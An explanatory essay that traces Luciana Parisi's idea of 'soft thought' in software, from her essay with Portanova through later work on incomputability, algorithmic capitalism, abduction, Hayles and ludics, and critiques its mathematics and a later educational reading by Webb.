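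Hansen acknowledges that Fazi says computation has a physical side, so they disagree about whether the formal side has a contingency of its own. Hansen also goes further than Whitehead, who wrote that each physical feeling gives rise to a "purely conceptual feeling" and so allowed for such feelings as long as they arose within an entity that also had physical ones. Hansen rejects eternal objects as a leftover of Platonism, but a follower of Whitehead needn't agree.

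In a passage that Hansen quotes, the computer scientist A. A. Cavia suggests that the indeterminacy lies in the "temporal nature of decision procedures" rather than in incomplete axioms. He draws on intuitionism, the view that a mathematical statement becomes true only when somebody constructs a proof of it. Suppose that a program has been running for an hour and nobody has proved whether it will stop. Most mathematicians would say that the answer already exists and we just don't know it, but an intuitionist would say that nothing yet makes either answer true.

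Cavia's proposal suits the halting problem, which arises only because there is no limit on how long one may have to wait for a program to stop. It also avoids treating Omega as a hidden input to programs. However, it depends on a disputed philosophy of mathematics, and it gives the adding program very little indeterminacy, since people can prove beforehand that it will stop. It also ties any remaining indeterminacy to the time needed to decide, which for a running program is the time a physical machine spends working.

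Hansen criticizes Fazi and doesn't discuss the essay on soft thought in his article. Applying his objection to the essay is an inference that needs some care, because Parisi and Portanova grant that physical prehensions always accompany conceptual ones. However, they describe the two as "parallel", which suggests that a program could conceptually prehend Omega while its circuits dealt only with 3 and 4. Whitehead is stricter, because he derives conceptual feelings from physical ones. If Parisi and Portanova follow him, the adding program's conceptual feelings have to start from the numbers that the machine physically holds, and Parisi and Portanova would need to explain how the program gets from those numbers to Omega.

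## How did soft thought lead to Parisi's later claims about automated reasoning?

Parisi and Portanova end their essay with a claim about power that doesn't depend on whether a program can prehend Omega. They say that soft thought opens up creative possibilities, but that businesses and governments can also profit from software's capacity to take in new ideas. The essay's last lines describe this as a new aesthetics of power.

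Parisi and Portanova rely here on debates about *pre-emption*, and cite the philosopher Brian Massumi. A government pre-empts a threat when it acts before the threat has taken a definite shape. They see something similar in an economy that makes money from thinking, where what is still open is turned into "packaged possibilities". For example, a music service might guess what a listener might come to enjoy and reduce those open possibilities to ten songs.

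This is a plausible account of how such businesses work, but it doesn't depend on soft thought. The service can profit from its guesses whether or not anything in the program feels a number. But if firms can sell the novelty that arises in software, finding it there doesn't free anyone from their control. Parisi kept returning to this problem over the next decade.

### *Contagious Architecture*

Parisi's book *Contagious Architecture* (2013) argues that algorithmic computation is a mode of thought in its own right. Its third chapter reuses the term "soft thought", opening with a section called "Soft thought" and closing with "Soft thought II". Parisi also kept Whitehead, metamodels and the architects R&Sie(n), whose later project *Une architecture des humeurs* has its own section. Dance no longer appears in the section titles, though she lectured on the book at Bucharest's National Dance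 Center in June 2013. The lecture announcement, which appears in the Bureau of Melodramatic Research's *Contagious Architecture* (2014), calls algorithmic automation "a new aesthetic form of power".

The main change is that Parisi now traces soft thought to incomputability. In the essay, soft thought was the numerical and logical thinking specific to software. In a passage that Webb (2026) quotes in *Thinking Softly with Incomputability*, Parisi writes that it "stems from the immanent ingression of incomputable data into digital programming". *Ingression* is Whitehead's word for the entry of an eternal object into an actual entity. One advantage of this change is that a falling stone no longer qualifies as soft thought just by realising a numerical pattern. But a program that adds 3 and 4 doesn't qualify either, unless Parisi can show that incomputable data enter it.

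She describes soft thought as only one of several modes of thought and decision making that have no direct relation to human thinking. She denies that it is "a new cognitive function" or "a transcendent form of rationality", which seems to mean that it is neither an extra mental skill, like a better memory, nor a higher reason that stands above ours. These denials stop readers from confusing soft thought with a superhuman mind, but they also make it harder to say what soft thought does. If it makes decisions, one would like to know which ones, and how they differ from those a programmer would predict from the code.

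Parisi's boldest claim in these passages is that "Randomness has become the condition of programming culture". She infers that people who govern through data can no longer count on the exact reproduction of rules, and have to work with "indeterminate probabilities". This is partly true. A tax office that scores returns for the risk of fraud acts on probabilities, not on a fixed list of offences. But the uncertainty in the score comes from the office's limited knowledge of taxpayers, not from anything incomputable. The random numbers programmers use are usually computable too. A short algorithm stretches one starting number into a long sequence with no visible pattern, and anyone who has the starting number can reproduce the whole sequence.

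The book repeats the essay's criticism of glitch art and adds a claim about rules. In a passage quoted in This Cage Is Worms' *Parisi on Incomputable Algorithms* (2013), Parisi writes that the incomputable points to a new idea of what a rule is, one that includes a quantity that cannot be compressed into simpler axioms.

### Trading machines and instrumental reason

Two years later, Parisi's *Instrumental Reason, Algorithmic Capitalism, and the Incomputable* (2015) started from the stock market. Parisi cites physicists at the University of Miami who thought that markets had entered an "all-machine phase" after high-frequency trading arrived in 2006. Programs traded with one another in milliseconds, while a person needs about a second to notice a danger and react. The physicists found many extreme events that lasted less than a second. Parisi asks whether critics of technology can still treat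 automation as the opposite of thinking.

The critics Parisi has in mind follow Theodor Adorno and Max Horkheimer, who argued that modern reason had become *instrumental*, meaning that people used it to find efficient means without considering whether the ends were worth pursuing. A computer looks like a clear example, since it will serve any purpose someone gives it. Among recent critics, Bernard Stiegler holds that capitalism reduces knowledge and desire to probabilities, and Maurizio Lazzarato describes automation as a way to govern people through debt, using credit reports and databases to measure everyone.

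Parisi accepts much of this, including that firms use adaptive software to exploit what people think and feel. But adaptive software changes in response to outside inputs, and she believes computation also has an internal dynamic, which comes from the incomputable and can revise both the rules and the ends they serve. She concludes that "a new alien mode of thought" is emerging.

This closely resembles soft thought, which also has no subject, depends on Chaitin's Omega, and belongs to programs that work properly. But Parisi doesn't use the term, and her references don't include the essay, the 2013 book, or Whitehead. Her argument also leaves out the idea that numbers have an aesthetic value. She writes freely of "automated cognition", although she had denied that soft thought was a cognitive function.

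The internal dynamic depends on a claim that she attributes to Chaitin, that in every computation the output is greater than the input. If she means length, 3 + 4 = 7 is already a counterexample. If she means information, the theory gives nearly the opposite result. Chaitin's field measures the information in a string *x* by K(*x*), the length of the shortest program that prints it. Suppose that a program *p*, with no input, prints *x*. Then

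K(*x*) ≤ |*p*|,

because *p* is itself one of the programs that print *x*. A short program can print a million digits of π, so its output is far longer than the program, but the digits contain no more information than the program does. With input data, the limit is roughly the information in the data plus the length of the program. So when Parisi writes that a system creates more randomness the more it calculates, she has mistaken length for information. A program can only add incompressible data if they come in from somewhere else.

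The trading programs don't support Parisi's claim about alien thought. Their speed isn't evidence for it, since an airbag also inflates before the driver can react. The programs are harder to predict than an airbag because they respond to one another, but feedback and delays could explain that unpredictability.

Her objection to the critics still holds. Someone who assumes that machines only carry out orders has little reason to study how they reach their results, and may miss effects that nobody ordered. Parisi (2019) goes further in *Media Ontology and Transcendental Instrumentality* and describes instruments as processing "new ends". People who take up running to lose weight sometimes find a new end in a similar way, when they start wanting to race. But in that case the runner adopts the new end, while Parisi's claim requires the instrument to adopt it.

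### Deduction, induction and abduction

In another article of the same year, *Critical Computation*, Parisi (2019) turned to machine learning. Programmers traditionally write a rule and the computer works out the results, whereas in machine learning people supply examples of the results they want and the system looks for a rule that produces them. Parisi follows the computer scientist Pedro Domingos in calling this the automation of automation, and treats it as a change in the kind of inference that machines perform.

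*Deduction* derives a conclusion that the premises already imply. If every number 12 bus stops at the station and this bus is a number 12, it will stop there. *Induction* generalises from cases. If the number 12 has been late on each of the last 20 Mondays, it is probably late on Mondays in general. *Abduction* proposes a hypothesis that would explain something puzzling. If no bus has come for an hour and nobody else is waiting, perhaps the company has moved the stop.

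Parisi takes the distinction between abduction, deduction and induction from the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce. He thought that only abduction introduces new explanatory ideas, after which deduction works out what follows from them and induction tests them. Parisi thinks that artificial intelligence began with deduction and that business now relies on induction from huge amounts of data. She wants a theory of machine reasoning that also includes hypotheses, though she allows that abduction "may or may not already be at work" in automated systems.

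Some of her examples show that a program can produce hypotheses. One is SOLAR, which Katsumi Inoue and colleagues used to fill gaps in networks of causes. Such a program has background knowledge *B* and an observation *G*, and looks for a hypothesis *H* such that *B* and *H* together imply *G*. This is logically equivalent to *B* and not-*G* together implying not-*H*, so the program can assume that the observation is false, deduce what follows, and negate the result. For example, the background knowledge might be that a car with a flat battery won't start, and the observation that the car won't start. If the program assumes that the car does start, it can deduce that the battery isn't flat. Negating this gives the hypothesis that the battery is flat.

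A hypothesis of this kind can be useful, and in a large network it might be one nobody had thought of. But the program reaches it by deduction from knowledge that people supplied, and it doesn't use incomputable quantities. SOLAR also differs greatly from the statistical learning systems that prompted Parisi's article.

Parisi draws on Whitehead again in the later article, mostly in the notes. The essay equated conceptual prehension with thought, but the article adds a higher level from Whitehead's *The Function of Reason*, at which reason builds general schemes out of relations between relations. Parisi writes that algorithmic cognition "is yet to acquire the function of reason", because algorithms cannot fully integrate or compress the incomputable. Incomputable quantities made calculation a kind of thought in the essay, whereas here they help explain why algorithms fall short of reason.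 She isn't consistent about this, since near the end of the article she also describes automated decisions as conceptual inferences that invent rules.

The Decoder reported in May 2026 that an internal OpenAI model had since produced an idea that was new to experts, a disproof of Paul Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof. The result is strong evidence that machines can do more than repeat what people have told them, as Parisi expected, but it doesn't support her explanation. The limits that Turing and Chaitin found apply to every general-purpose computer, including one used only for spreadsheets, so they can't explain why this system found a disproof and the spreadsheet didn't. The model's training and search method are more likely explanations.

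### The disagreement with Hayles

*Critical Computation* also replies to the literary scholar N. Katherine Hayles, who distinguishes conscious thinking, *nonconscious cognition* and material processes. Nonconscious cognition interprets information and responds to it flexibly without awareness, and Hayles finds it in people, animals and technical systems. People design both hammers and trading algorithms for a purpose, but in her view only the algorithm has nonconscious cognition, because its purpose is built into how it handles data and makes quick decisions. She also points out that such systems can act in the fraction of a second before human consciousness catches up.

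Parisi agrees that machines can do cognitive work without consciousness, but she objects on political as well as philosophical grounds to equating intelligence with fast, unconscious matching of data. Intelligence in that sense is just what technology companies already sell, and it seems to leave no place for rules, explanations or criticism. She worries that theorists who welcomed the end of rigid, deductive reason have given up on reasoning altogether.

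Parisi frames her later claims with a distinction from the philosopher Wilfrid Sellars. The *scientific image* describes people as physical systems, while the *manifest image* describes them as persons who give and ask for reasons. Parisi thinks that old-fashioned AI and the theory of nonconscious cognition both base their account of thinking on a scientific description, the first of symbols and the second of bodies and networks. She prefers to see logic as growing out of social practice. People use data in certain ways, and rules make those uses explicit. Machines that process the data may then help form the rules.

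Hayles can fairly reply that she never said nonconscious cognition was all there is to thinking, and that she reserves the word "thinking" for something more. If the trading algorithm only matches patterns, describing it that way is not a flaw in her account. Parisi adds a reason to look for systems that do more, and a warning against treating today's commercial software as the model for all machine intelligence. Neither point requires soft thought, and Parisi's appeal to social practice even goes against the essay she wrote with Portanova, which located thought in code itself, apart from anyone's use of it.

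### Ludics and the category "human"

In *Interactive Computation and Artificial Epistemologies*, Parisi (2021) asks what "algorithmic thought" is. The article appears in a special section on that subject, which Fazi introduced as a search for the thought "produced or made possible" by algorithmic operations. This is a looser idea than soft thought, because an algorithm could make thought possible for people without thinking itself, just as a telescope makes discoveries possible without discovering anything.

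Parisi now draws on the Jamaican philosopher Sylvia Wynter. Wynter argues that people become human through the stories and codes of their society as well as through biology, an idea she calls the *sociogenic principle*. In her view, Europeans took their own image of man for humanity as such, and so ranked everyone else as less human. Parisi applies this to AI, arguing that theories that model machine cognition on the brain and those that model it on formal logic both carry on a particular story about where human intelligence comes from. She and Portanova had already refused to measure software against the human mind in their essay, but for metaphysical reasons, whereas Parisi's reasons in 2021 are historical and political.

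Parisi's alternative is "ludic logic", after the French logician Jean-Yves Girard's *ludics*. Girard starts with moves and countermoves, whereas logicians usually start with statements and ask whether they are true. Suppose someone claims that every shop in the street sells milk. A challenger names a shop, the first person points to the milk in its window, and the challenger gives up. In ludics, a claim's meaning depends on how it fares in all such exchanges, so no outside judge has to supply it. Each move also has a location, which fits Parisi's description of algorithmic rules as "interactive localities".

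This changes her account of where novelty comes from. In 2015 she associated interaction with the adaptive software of capitalism and looked for a deeper dynamic in the incomputable. In 2021 she finds promise in interaction, though between rules rather than between a program and its customers. Ludics suits a theory of thought without a thinker because it describes reasoning as an exchange that needs no mind. It is less clear that ludics helps with Wynter's problem. A bank could let applicants challenge every step of a loan decision and still keep its own definition of a reliable borrower, and changing the logic wouldn't alter that definition.

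### Soft thought in education

Webb applies the term "soft thought" to machine learning and education, defining it as the ways in which algorithms "learn about" the ingression of incomputability. The idea of learning is Webb's addition, since Parisi says only that soft thought stems from this ingression in the sentence Webb cites. A fixed program that never learns could therefore have soft thought on Parisi's account but not on Webb's.

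A second, more serious problem is that Webb attributes to Parisi and Portanova the position of their opponents. Webb contrasts rule-based learning with "open learning", which arises from a body's interactions with its surroundings, and credits them with the view that open learning "cannot be programmed" because it is a matter of "affective consciousness and experience". Those words come from their essay, but there they are about cognition and summarise the enactivism of Varela and Thompson. Parisi and Portanova immediately add that this theory is insufficient to explain soft thinking. Webb also cites page 400 of *Contagious Architecture* for another quotation, but the book has 392 pages.

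Webb also makes mistakes about the mathematics. Webb writes that an endless algorithm produces Omega, but no algorithm can list Omega's digits. Webb correctly says that Gödel's theorems show the limits of axioms "but not necessarily the limits of math to explain the world", yet then concludes that the world can't be reduced to mathematics, which doesn't follow.

Webb concedes that the halting problem has had little influence on many of the people who develop large language models. This is understandable, because such a model does a fixed amount of arithmetic to produce each word or part of a word, so its developers know that step will finish. Webb still hopes that soft thought will provide a basis for "alien learning", new ways of learning that involve chance and contingency. Students may well learn unexpected things from a chatbot, but its training data, the students' questions and the random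 choice among likely words could all account for that, and Webb gives no reason to credit incomputability instead.
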